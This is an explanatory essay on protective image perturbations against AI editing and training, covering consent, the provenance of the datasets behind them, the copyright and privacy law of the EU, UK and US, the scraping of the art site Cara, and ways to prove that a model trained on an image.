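Dan can do little by himself, because his face is in the file that Maya posted, and protecting his own copy doesn't change hers. One person's precaution can help another when the edit combines separate pictures. In an example from Grebe and colleagues, an editor was asked to put two people from separate pictures together in a romantic nightclub scene, and protecting one of the pictures was enough to spoil the edit.

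### Why a perturbation is not a refusal

A refusal works only if the other person can notice it and understand what it covers. Designers try to make protective perturbations invisible, so a stranger who downloads Maya's photograph cannot know that she objects to edits. If his edit fails, he may blame the software. A developer who would willingly have left the picture out of a training set gets no warning either. Nightshade's makers even advise artists not to label poisoned pictures.

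Zhang and colleagues define success differently for protections and for provenance marks, which owners add to help prove where an image came from. A protection succeeds if the unwanted system fails to produce its intended output, while a provenance mark succeeds if a designated verifier can detect it.

If a detector can recognise a perturbation, the perturbation can serve as some evidence that the artist objects. A developer whose software recognises Glaze on a painting and removes it can hardly claim to have thought the artist didn't mind. But detection shows only that somebody ran a tool. In Maya's case, it wouldn't show whether Dan had agreed to the post or which uses she wanted to prevent.

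Those details matter because people rarely object to every use. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, argue that a plain yes or no can't deal with shared ownership, imitation of a person's likeness and the open-ended uses of AI output. They propose that rights holders set conditions, and that an AI agent check each request against them before the generator runs. Dan could allow friends to brighten the photograph but refuse edits that place him in a nightclub. A perturbation can't allow one edit and block the other. But the proposal needs the cooperation of whoever runs the generator, and a person using an editor at home could leave the check out.

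People also change their minds. In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025), almost all the creative workers who took part thought that AI could not yet replace their work, but many worried about later versions. The paper concludes that asking for consent only once, at the start, may harm workers later. Maya faces a similar problem because once others have saved copies of her images, she cannot remove her perturbation from those copies or strengthen it when a new editor comes out.

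Treating the absence of a perturbation as permission would be a worse mistake. The image's owner may never have heard of these tools, may lack a suitable computer or may have posted the image before any tool existed. A website may also have removed the perturbation by compressing the file. None of these is a decision to allow training or editing. If developers could treat unprotected images as free to use, the tools would leave everyone who doesn't use them worse off. Inferring Dan's consent would also be wrong because Maya, not Dan, chose whether to protect the photograph.

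### Who should carry the burden

Someone who wants to use another person's photograph is normally expected to ask. Protective perturbations leave the work to the people who might be harmed. These people have to learn about the threat, find a tool that still works, run it on every picture and accept some visible noise, while a stranger who copies the pictures does not have to do anything. People with little time or technical knowledge get the least protection, and others may blame them for not using these tools.

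*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) makes a broader version of this argument. Drawing on the legal scholar Daniel Solove, it argues that leaving people to manage their own privacy gives them too much responsibility and does nothing about harms to groups or society. It adds that responsibility becomes hard to locate when one organisation collects data, another processes it and a third uses it to build a model. Each can assume that another obtained consent. Maya's photograph could pass through a web crawler, a published list of links and a model developer before anyone generates a picture of Dan, and Dan may not know any of them exist.

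Supporters of image protection reply that people need something they can use now. Zhang and colleagues note that lawsuits and regulation respond to misuse after it has happened, while an image's owner can act only before releasing it. A court ruling in three years won't help someone whose classmates are making fake pictures of her this week. Protecting a photograph also doesn't excuse the person who misuses it.

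Removing individual choice has risks too. *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020) discusses whether consumers should share the burden of authorising AI, or whether the law should accept that consent is often impractical and find other protections. It warns that, without a consent requirement, less respectable businesses could gradually weaken their obligations and people would feel even more powerless.

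The reply is a good reason to offer people these tools, but a poor one for companies or lawmakers to rely on them. It also depends on the tools working. If ordinary compression removes the perturbation, Maya's work doesn't make Dan any safer. The tools also give people in Dan's position no way to protect themselves, because they can't run one on a file that someone else posts.

A collective decision could cover them. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) presents a hypothetical case in which a national data protection authority convenes an assembly to decide whether a company may train a generator on images uploaded to its website. The company explains its plans, independent experts describe the legal position and the technical risks, and the assembly includes women and racialised people because AI systems have harmed these groups before. This would shift work from individuals to institutions.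 But an assembly could also vote to allow training that Dan would have refused, and it could not stop a stranger from editing images on his own computer.

### Where the protecting models' images came from

Many protections use Stable Diffusion as their surrogate model. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the model's first version was trained on the English part of LAION-5B, a collection of links to captioned images, and then on 170 million high-resolution images from the same collection.

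Schuhmann and colleagues (2022) built the LAION-5B dataset from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages with more than 50 billion images. They used CLIP to select 5.8 billion image links whose captions matched the pictures. OpenAI had trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images that it kept private, so outsiders can't check what permission OpenAI had to use them.

Schuhmann and colleagues relied for permission on robots.txt, a file that websites can use to turn crawlers away. They reasoned that users, through this file, "consent to their sites being crawled". But on a social network the company controls the file, so if a crawler found Maya's photograph there, the permission would have come from the company, not from any of the four parties to the photograph. Schuhmann and colleagues concede that people in the pictures "might not have given their consent" even to the upload. They did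 not notify anyone. A university ethics office told them that the project needed no review because the images were public and the researchers did not interact with the people in them.

They did provide a search tool and a removal request form, but removing a link leaves the picture online and can't alter a model that has already trained on it. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) reports that LAION withdrew the whole collection in December 2023, after a researcher found child sexual abuse material among the linked images, and released a version without those links in August 2024. This also left models trained on the earlier version unchanged.

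DiffUE, which protects pictures by changing their semantic code, depends on a diffusion autoencoder. Meerza and colleagues say they used pre-trained versions "trained on different datasets" but do not name the datasets. Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues (2021) introduced this kind of model in *Diffusion Autoencoders*. They trained their main face model on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ) and showed that it also worked on CelebA-HQ, which Meerza and colleagues used to test portraits. DiffUE's face experiments therefore probably used the FFHQ model.

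NVIDIA's *Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ)* page describes 70,000 faces cropped from photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site. NVIDIA took only photographs that their publishers had licensed for free non-commercial use and adaptation. Harvey (2023), in *FFHQ Dataset*, counts 67,646 photographs from 14,522 accounts, as some photographs supplied more than one face. He objects that neither the photographers nor the people pictured had explicitly agreed to this use. He also cites age estimates that put about 12,600 of the faces under 18.

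If Maya had put the dinner photograph on Flickr under such a licence, NVIDIA could have included Dan's face without asking him. He would need Maya's help to remove it, because NVIDIA's search works by Flickr username and its removal procedure starts with the account holder hiding, deleting, tagging or relicensing the photograph. Deleting the photograph from Flickr doesn't remove it from the dataset unless someone also emails NVIDIA. Harvey found that, by August 2023, 7,734 photographs still in the dataset were no longer public on Flickr.

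CelebA-HQ has even less permission behind it. It comes from CelebA, which contains 202,599 pictures of 10,177 celebrities. According to MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset* page, the images came from the internet and do not belong to the laboratory, and they may be used only for non-commercial research. The page does not mention permission from photographers or celebrities. *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation* (2017) describes how its researchers made CelebA-HQ by sharpening and enlarging these pictures, cropping each around a face and keeping the best 30,000. Some of the originals showed crowds, so they included people other than the celebrities.

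Relying on the uploader's licence remains common. Open Future (2023) describes how MegaFace, a face-recognition dataset with three million openly licensed photographs, became an example of the tension between sharing photographs freely and protecting the people in them. *When Eyes Betray AI* (2026) used openly licensed pictures of people looking at each other and sought no further consent from them. It says its records let users respect "each subject's upstream terms", but the uploader chose those terms, and the subjects may never have seen them.

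### Is it inconsistent to protect people with these models?

Meerza and colleagues introduce DiffUE as a response to companies that scrape personal images without consent. If scraping is wrong because people did not consent, the same objection applies to using the faces on which they tested DiffUE, and probably those that trained its autoencoder. The people in those pictures get nothing in return. Each new study that uses such datasets also gives others a reason to keep sharing them. Harvey reports in *Creative Commons Biometrics* that several withdrawn face datasets soon reappeared as copies because researchers valued them too much to give them up.

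Critics of AI datasets have faced the same charge. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen exhibited pictures from face datasets to show how such collections treat people. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) argues that they should have asked the people pictured for permission first, and that offering to put things right afterwards can't replace informed consent, which must come beforehand. By that standard, the removal procedures for LAION-5B and FFHQ are useful but don't supply the missing consent.

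However, someone can object to scraping because of its consequences, such as face recognition or fake pictures. Computing a perturbation with Stable Diffusion doesn't identify or display anyone in its training data. It collects no new images, and refusing to use the model would not remove anyone's picture from that data. Maya also has a practical reason to use Stable Diffusion, because a perturbation works best when the surrogate resembles the model that the unauthorised user will run. If she gave it up on principle, people who want to misuse her photograph could still use the model.

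This is a convincing defence of using Stable Diffusion as a surrogate, and of testing protections with the purifiers that unauthorised users are likely to choose. It doesn't extend to DiffUE's autoencoder, because the unauthorised user trains a classifier and never runs the autoencoder. The autoencoder therefore doesn't have to match anything the user runs, and researchers could train one on faces of people who consented. The defence is weaker still for test portraits, which only need to be realistic pictures of faces.

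Collecting pictures with permission takes more work, but researchers have done it. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* cites three older face collections, JAFFE, CK and FERET, whose makers obtained informed consent and prohibited redistribution. Meerza and colleagues used portraits of their survey participants, and a larger group of volunteers could have replaced the celebrities.

Researchers who study privacy don't always see a need to notify the people whose images they use. *Privacy-Aware Visual Language Models* (2024) took its images from the cleaned-up version of LAION-5B without doing so, and describes this as standard practice for datasets collected from the web. That explains the choice but can't justify it, because the practice itself is in dispute.

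For ethical reasons, Grebe and colleagues generated the people in VetoBench, their test of protections against editing, with Google's Gemini instead of scraping pictures from the web. Nobody will therefore find themselves in one of its defamatory or violent scenes. But Gemini presumably learned to draw people from pictures of real ones, which raises the question of whether those people consented. Synthetic portraits may also differ from real photographs in ways that affect a perturbation, and the team ran a further test on photographs. Synthetic people are still clearly the better choice for the riskiest edits, because leaked edits of a real person would harm that person.

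## Ownership of images and the law on training

Priya, who took the photograph at the birthday dinner, almost certainly owns its copyright. Maya, who protected and posted the file, owns none of the copyright, and neither does Dan, whose face is in the picture. Strictly, Maya needs Priya's permission to alter and publish the picture, though Priya may have given it informally by sending the file. An image owner may therefore have no copyright to enforce.

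### What each right covers

Copyright covers a particular picture but not its style, and it usually belongs to the picture's maker or the maker's employer. The US Copyright Act excludes ideas, and European law likewise protects only their expression, so an artist can't sue someone merely for painting the way she does. Glaze is designed to protect an artist's style, which copyright leaves anyone free to imitate.

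EVOX Productions sued several companies that make image generators over about 104,000 licensed car photographs. According to PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026), three defendants replied in October 2026 that the outputs copy only a photographic "look", that training was fair use and that the claims came too late. The first argument covers only what a model generates. A developer also copies each picture to train on it, and that copying can infringe copyright even if no output resembles the picture.

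The people in a photograph have separate rights:

| Right | Usual holder | What it can prevent | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Photographer or artist | Copying, adapting or publishing a particular picture | Imitating a style |
| Data protection (EU and UK) | Anyone identifiable in the picture | Some collection and use by organisations | Purely personal or household use |
| Likeness (California) | The person shown | Using a face to advertise or sell something | Most private use |

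Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data no matter who took it. A developer needs a legal basis to train on it, but consent is only one option. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board accepted that developers can sometimes rely on their "legitimate interests", if they need the data and people's interests don't outweigh theirs. A Cologne court applied this reasoning in May 2025 when it refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts, partly because users could object to the training.

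The rules are stricter for face recognition. The GDPR generally prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone unless an exception such as explicit consent applies, and Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they scan a face. But a person who fine-tunes a model on someone else's face at home may fall under the GDPR's household exception, at least until they post the results publicly.

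### The EU's opt-out

Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, the automated analysis of data to find patterns. They may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. Rights holders can opt out by expressly reserving their rights "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". They can't opt out of the separate exception in Article 3, which covers scientific research by research organisations and cultural heritage institutions.

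Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, tested these rules in a lawsuit against LAION, the organisation behind LAION-5B. LAION had downloaded one of his photographs from a stock agency to check whether the image matched its caption. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated downloads. The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024 under the research exception.

The city's higher court rejected Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It held that the general exception applied too, because he had not shown that software in 2021 could read a reservation written in ordinary language. A developer who crawls the web now might not win on that point, because language models can easily read terms of use.

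As Zhang and colleagues note, the EU's AI Act also requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and honour machine-readable reservations of rights. They must use state-of-the-art technology to look for these reservations, and the Act's preamble applies this duty wherever the training took place. The duties began in August 2025, but companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

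A person who fine-tunes someone else's model usually has none of these duties. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they generally become a provider only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Five minutes of fine-tuning with DreamBooth uses far less. Article 4 still applies to the copying, so an artist who has reserved her rights could object to the fine-tuning if she learned of it.

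### Fair use in the United States

American law has no equivalent opt-out. A developer who copies a picture without permission usually argues fair use, and a court weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the developer took, and the effect on the work's market. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, the courts had not settled how fair use applies to AI training.

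Two California judges ruled for AI companies in June 2025, in cases about books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training a language model on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to Williams. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. The remaining claim that Meta distributed the books goes to a hearing in February 2027, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026).

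Chhabria thought that a model could harm the market for a work by flooding it with competing works, even if none of them copied it. Alsup disagreed, comparing this complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. If other courts follow Chhabria, an illustrator could use a flood of imitations in her style as evidence against fair use, although the imitations might not infringe her copyright.

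The first appeal court to rule on training sided with the rights holder, but on unusual facts. ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. A contractor used thousands of Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of points of law) to write about 25,000 training memos. In September, the Third Circuit held in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026) that this was not fair use, because ROSS aimed to compete directly and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose.

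She called it "an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's product was not generative AI, since it only returned passages from existing judicial opinions. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers still expected others to test the ruling's reach almost immediately. Like ROSS, someone who fine-tunes a generator on an illustrator's work and sells the results to the illustrator's customers is a direct competitor, but the comparison is incomplete because the generator produces new pictures. The ruling binds federal trial courts in only a few eastern states, and the main cases about image generators are in California.

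The next fair-use ruling may come from a New York case involving OpenAI. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in September 2026 to decide the fair-use question without a trial. Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. In one of them, the Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argues that developers can already buy training licences, so unlicensed training costs creators income.

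### *Andersen v. Stability AI*

The longest-running American case about image generators began in January 2023, when three artists sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt. According to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*, their claims included copyright infringement through works generated "in the style" of the artists and violation of their publicity rights. Judge William Orrick largely dismissed the complaint in October 2023 but let the artists amend it.

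The artists did better in August 2024, when Orrick found it plausible that distributing the AI product amounts to distributing their works, according to JIPEL, a New York University law journal. He said such theories depend on whether the systems contain the works in some form, a question he would consider again after the parties had exchanged evidence.

Artists may have to wait until at least January 2028 for a definite American answer about image generators. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the hearing is now on 29 September 2027, with no trial date. Runway has joined the defendants in that case. Getty Images, the stock-photo company, is suing Stability AI separately in the US, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Case Management and Scheduling Order* (2025) schedules that jury trial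 for January 2028.

### Getty's British case and whether a model is a copy

Getty also sued Stability AI in London, hoping to stop the company from training on its pictures. Tobitt (2025) reports in Press Gazette that Getty withdrew that part of the case during the trial, after accepting that there was no evidence of training in the UK. So the court never decided whether such training would infringe British copyright. UK law has an exception for data mining, but only for non-commercial research.

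Getty kept a narrower claim. British law forbids importing an "infringing copy", which can include an article made abroad if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion's weights were such a copy (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). In November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*), but she rejected the claim because the model did not store Getty's pictures and so was not a copy of them.

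For now, a company can train a model abroad and offer it in the UK without the weights alone infringing copyright. Getty has permission to appeal on this point, which the judge said could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models. Stability AI was refused permission to appeal a finding that it had infringed Getty's trade marks, Mondaq reports. That finding concerned some generated images that carried Getty's watermarks.

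A week after the Getty ruling, a Munich court held that OpenAI's language models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised and that the data-mining exception didn't cover those copies. The court had evidence that the models could reproduce the lyrics almost word for word, which helps reconcile its decision with the Getty ruling. A large image generator probably retains little of most pictures in its training set, but a model fine-tuned on four photographs of one person may retain much more. That would give the photographer a stronger argument that the model contains copies of her work.

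### Sexual edits

If an edit is sexual, the person shown has remedies that don't depend on copyright. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it a crime to create or request such a picture of an adult, even if nobody publishes it. An EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise publishing sexual deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm.

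None of these laws would cover an edit that puts a fully clothed Dan in a nightclub. He would have to rely on data protection, defamation or harassment law, and the result would depend heavily on what the picture implied and where it appeared.

### Is a perturbation a reservation of rights?

No court has ruled on whether a protective perturbation can reserve an owner's rights under Article 4. The article's wording makes it unlikely that one can, because the reservation must be express and most perturbations are designed to go unnoticed. A perturbation also doesn't identify the rights holder or mention data mining. Maya's perturbation, for example, could have been added by someone with no authority to reserve rights.

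An artist could answer that the AI Act requires providers to use state-of-the-art technology to find reservations, and that LightShed can detect Nightshade. This argument is stronger for a well-known tool that artists use only to resist AI training than for a pattern that nobody else can recognise. Even then, a court would have to accept the traces of a program as an express reservation.

It would be easier for her to add a written reservation to her website and the file's metadata. Such a notice suits Glaze, whose users want developers to stay away, but it would defeat the purpose of Nightshade. An artist who follows the advice to leave poisoned pictures unlabelled may therefore give up her clearest legal objection to the training.

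### May someone remove it?

Many countries forbid people to bypass technical protection measures such as encryption. Courts have not yet tested whether a perturbation counts as such a measure, and the answer could differ between the United States and Europe.

Section 1201 of the US Copyright Act bans bypassing a measure that controls *access* to a work. Such a measure must require information, a process or a treatment to be applied, with the copyright owner's authority, before anyone can gain access. Anyone who visits the page can see a protected photograph without a password or key, so the protection fits this definition poorly.

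The same section also covers measures that protect a copyright owner's other rights, such as copying and adaptation. A perturbation against editing plausibly qualifies, since an edited photograph is often an adaptation. The case for Glaze is weaker because style isn't among the owner's rights, and its perturbation doesn't stop anyone from copying the file. For these measures, the law bans making or supplying tools designed to get around them, but not the act itself. A stranger who purified a photograph wouldn't be liable under this section, but whoever supplied him with a specialised removal tool might be. Supplying a general-purpose editor that happens to remove perturbations would probably be allowed.

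The EU's 2001 copyright directive is more promising for the owner. It covers technology designed to restrict acts that the rights holder has not authorised, and its examples include encryption, scrambling "or other transformation of the work". A perturbation literally transforms the work. The directive also bans the act of bypassing such technology, which the American rule on copying and adaptation does not.

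But the measure has to be effective, meaning that it achieves its protective aim. A court might doubt that a perturbation is effective if it disappears when a website compresses the file. The person who removes the measure must also know, or have reason to know, what they are doing. Someone who accidentally erases an invisible pattern while enlarging a photograph would not be liable. A developer who ran LightShed on every scraped painting would find it hard to claim ignorance.

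American law separately protects copyright management information, such as an artist's name or terms of use attached to a work. It is illegal to remove this information while knowing, or having reason to know, that doing so will help or hide infringement. A perturbation meant only to disrupt a model contains no such information. A watermark that encodes the artist's name and a ban on training could qualify, but claims over its removal are also hard to win. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reports that a California judge dismissed one artist's claim that Meta had removed such information from training images, but gave the artist a chance to correct its defects.

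### Could the person who poisons an image be liable?

Critics have compared Nightshade to a cyberattack, but no court has decided whether publishing a poisoned picture breaks computer-crime law. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of information and, as a result, intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. "Damage" includes impairing the integrity of data or a program, which could cover causing a model to draw cats when someone asks for dogs.

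A prosecutor would still have to address how the picture reached the developer's computer. An artist who posts a poisoned painting on her own page sends nothing to the developer. The developer fetches the file, possibly after ignoring a request not to, and chooses to train on it. The picture is hers and its caption is true. But she uses Nightshade because she hopes it will damage a model, which could help the prosecutor prove intention, normally the hardest element to prove.

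The UK's Computer Misuse Act raises similar questions, since it covers unauthorised acts that are intended to impair a program or the reliability of data, or are reckless about doing so. A court would have to decide whether publishing a picture on one's own page is an unauthorised act in relation to someone else's computer.

Her legal position gets worse when she distributes poisoned pictures beyond her own page. Submitting them directly to a research dataset looks much more like an attack, especially if they have false captions or people rely on the resulting model for medical decisions. Selling them under a training licence would probably breach the contract, and a website's terms may forbid harmful uploads. Glaze and the protections against editing carry less risk because they are meant to spoil only what someone does with the protected pictures. However, MIRAGE might breach a platform's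 rules because it triggers moderation filters.

### Opt-out signals and the scraping of Cara

Legal reservations depend on signals that a crawler can read, but these signals don't physically prevent copying. The oldest is robots.txt, and some art sites add a "NoAI" tag to their pages. A photographer can put a reservation in a file's metadata, though websites often strip metadata from uploads. Companies that sign the code of practice under the EU's AI Act promise to obey robots.txt and other established signals.

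Cara, the art-sharing site with Glaze built in, had asked developers to stay away more clearly than most. The photographer Zhang Jingna founded it for artists who object to AI training, and its terms forbid unauthorised scraping. It had about 1.5 million registered users in August 2026, when three people scraped it within ten days despite its NoAI tags, as Nanda (2026), in *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats*, reports. 林 (2026), in *作品進AI資料集後，創作者怎麼找*, a Taiwanese report, distinguishes what each of them took:

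| Date in August 2026 | What the scraper collected |
|---|---|
| 13 | About 12 million images |
| 15 | About 9 million links to images |
| 22 | About 123,000 images, with names, locations, comments and posts |

The first scraper called the scrape a "fun project", according to AsiaOne's *Singapore photographer devastated after 12 million images on anti-AI art platform scraped* (2026). PCWPlus' *Egy Reddit-felhasználó azt állítja, sikeresen ellopta a Cara teljes adatbázisát* reports that he said it cost him ten dollars, even though Cara had systems to keep bots out. Zhang told Nanda that it cost her a few thousand dollars in server fees. The scraper apologised and deleted the collection after seeing how upset the artists were, but by then he had inspired an imitator with no scraping experience, who used generative AI to do it.

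The imitator's list of links appeared on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data. According to 林, Hugging Face responded to complaints by saying that it hosted only links to public pages and no copies of the artworks, and it left the list up. LAION-5B also contains links instead of images, so an artist who complains about it faces the same difficulty. She can break the link by taking down her picture, but this also removes it from the site where clients look for her.

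Zhang had raised 70,000 dollars for legal action by late August. The artists own the copyrights, so Cara may have to base its claims on its terms of use and the burden on its servers. Such claims are uncertain in the United States. In 2024, Judge Alsup dismissed a suit by X, formerly Twitter, against the scraping company Bright Data, partly because X was using its terms to control the copying of posts that belonged to its users. He held that copyright law took priority over such claims.

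The third collection also raises a privacy problem. An article in the *California Law Review*, quoted by Nanda, argues that scraping "violates nearly all of the key principles of privacy laws". Regulators have been more permissive. Singapore's July 2026 guidance lets organisations collect publicly available personal data for generative AI without consent, though they must assess carefully whether data behind a paywall or registration page counts as public.

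Opt-out signals may still be useful despite Cara's experience, since all three scrapers were individuals with little to lose. A large company that sells a model in Europe has a legal duty to look for reservations and a reputation to protect. Defaults can also help artists who would never find the setting. *ArtStation Has New Owners* (Plunkett, 2026) reports that the new owners of ArtStation, a larger portfolio site, announced in September 2026 that they would make protection against AI training the default. But if one individual publishes a collection without its tags, a company that downloads it later may never see that the artists had opted out.

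### Showing that a model trained on an image

The most direct evidence is the training dataset. An artist can search a public dataset such as LAION-5B for her web addresses, but most companies don't publish their data, and the summaries required by the AI Act list the main sources but not individual pictures. Zhang and Cara's first scraper are developing a tool called Lantern to search new public datasets. According to 林, an artist would give it a one-way fingerprint of each picture, and it would notify her of a match without storing the picture. The developers haven't published its accuracy or a release date.

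If the training data is secret, a model's behaviour can offer clues about it. Getty's watermarks in Stable Diffusion's output were good evidence that the model had trained on Getty's pictures. A resemblance to an artist's style is much weaker evidence, because the model could have learned the style from other artists or from copies posted by fans.

An owner with access to the weights can also measure the denoising loss on her picture. A model tends to predict noise slightly better for pictures it was trained on than for similar ones it was not. The difference may be too small to detect for one picture among billions, but it should be easier to find in a model fine-tuned on a handful of pictures. If she has protected the picture, she needs to compare it with other protected pictures, because the perturbation changes the loss.

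She could also prepare for such a test before publishing. Suppose she makes 100 faint marks of equal strength, picks one at random, adds it to all her pictures and keeps the other 99 secret. Because she picked the mark at random, a model that was not trained on her pictures has only a 1 in 100 chance of responding most strongly to it. If a model does respond most strongly to it, this is fair evidence of training. However, if she tests 100 models that were not trained on her pictures, she should expect about one false match. She would also need detailed measurements that commercial services rarely provide, and purification could remove the mark before training.

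A lawsuit can give an artist much better access to a company's training data, because American courts can order the company to disclose it. She still has to show that the picture is hers. 林 advises artists to keep layered originals, records of publication dates, correspondence about licences, and screenshots of any dataset page that lists their work. If the work was first published in the United States, she normally has to register the copyright before she can sue. Evidence that a model was trained on her picture may not show where the training took place. Getty dropped the training claim in its British lawsuit because it lacked evidence of the location.
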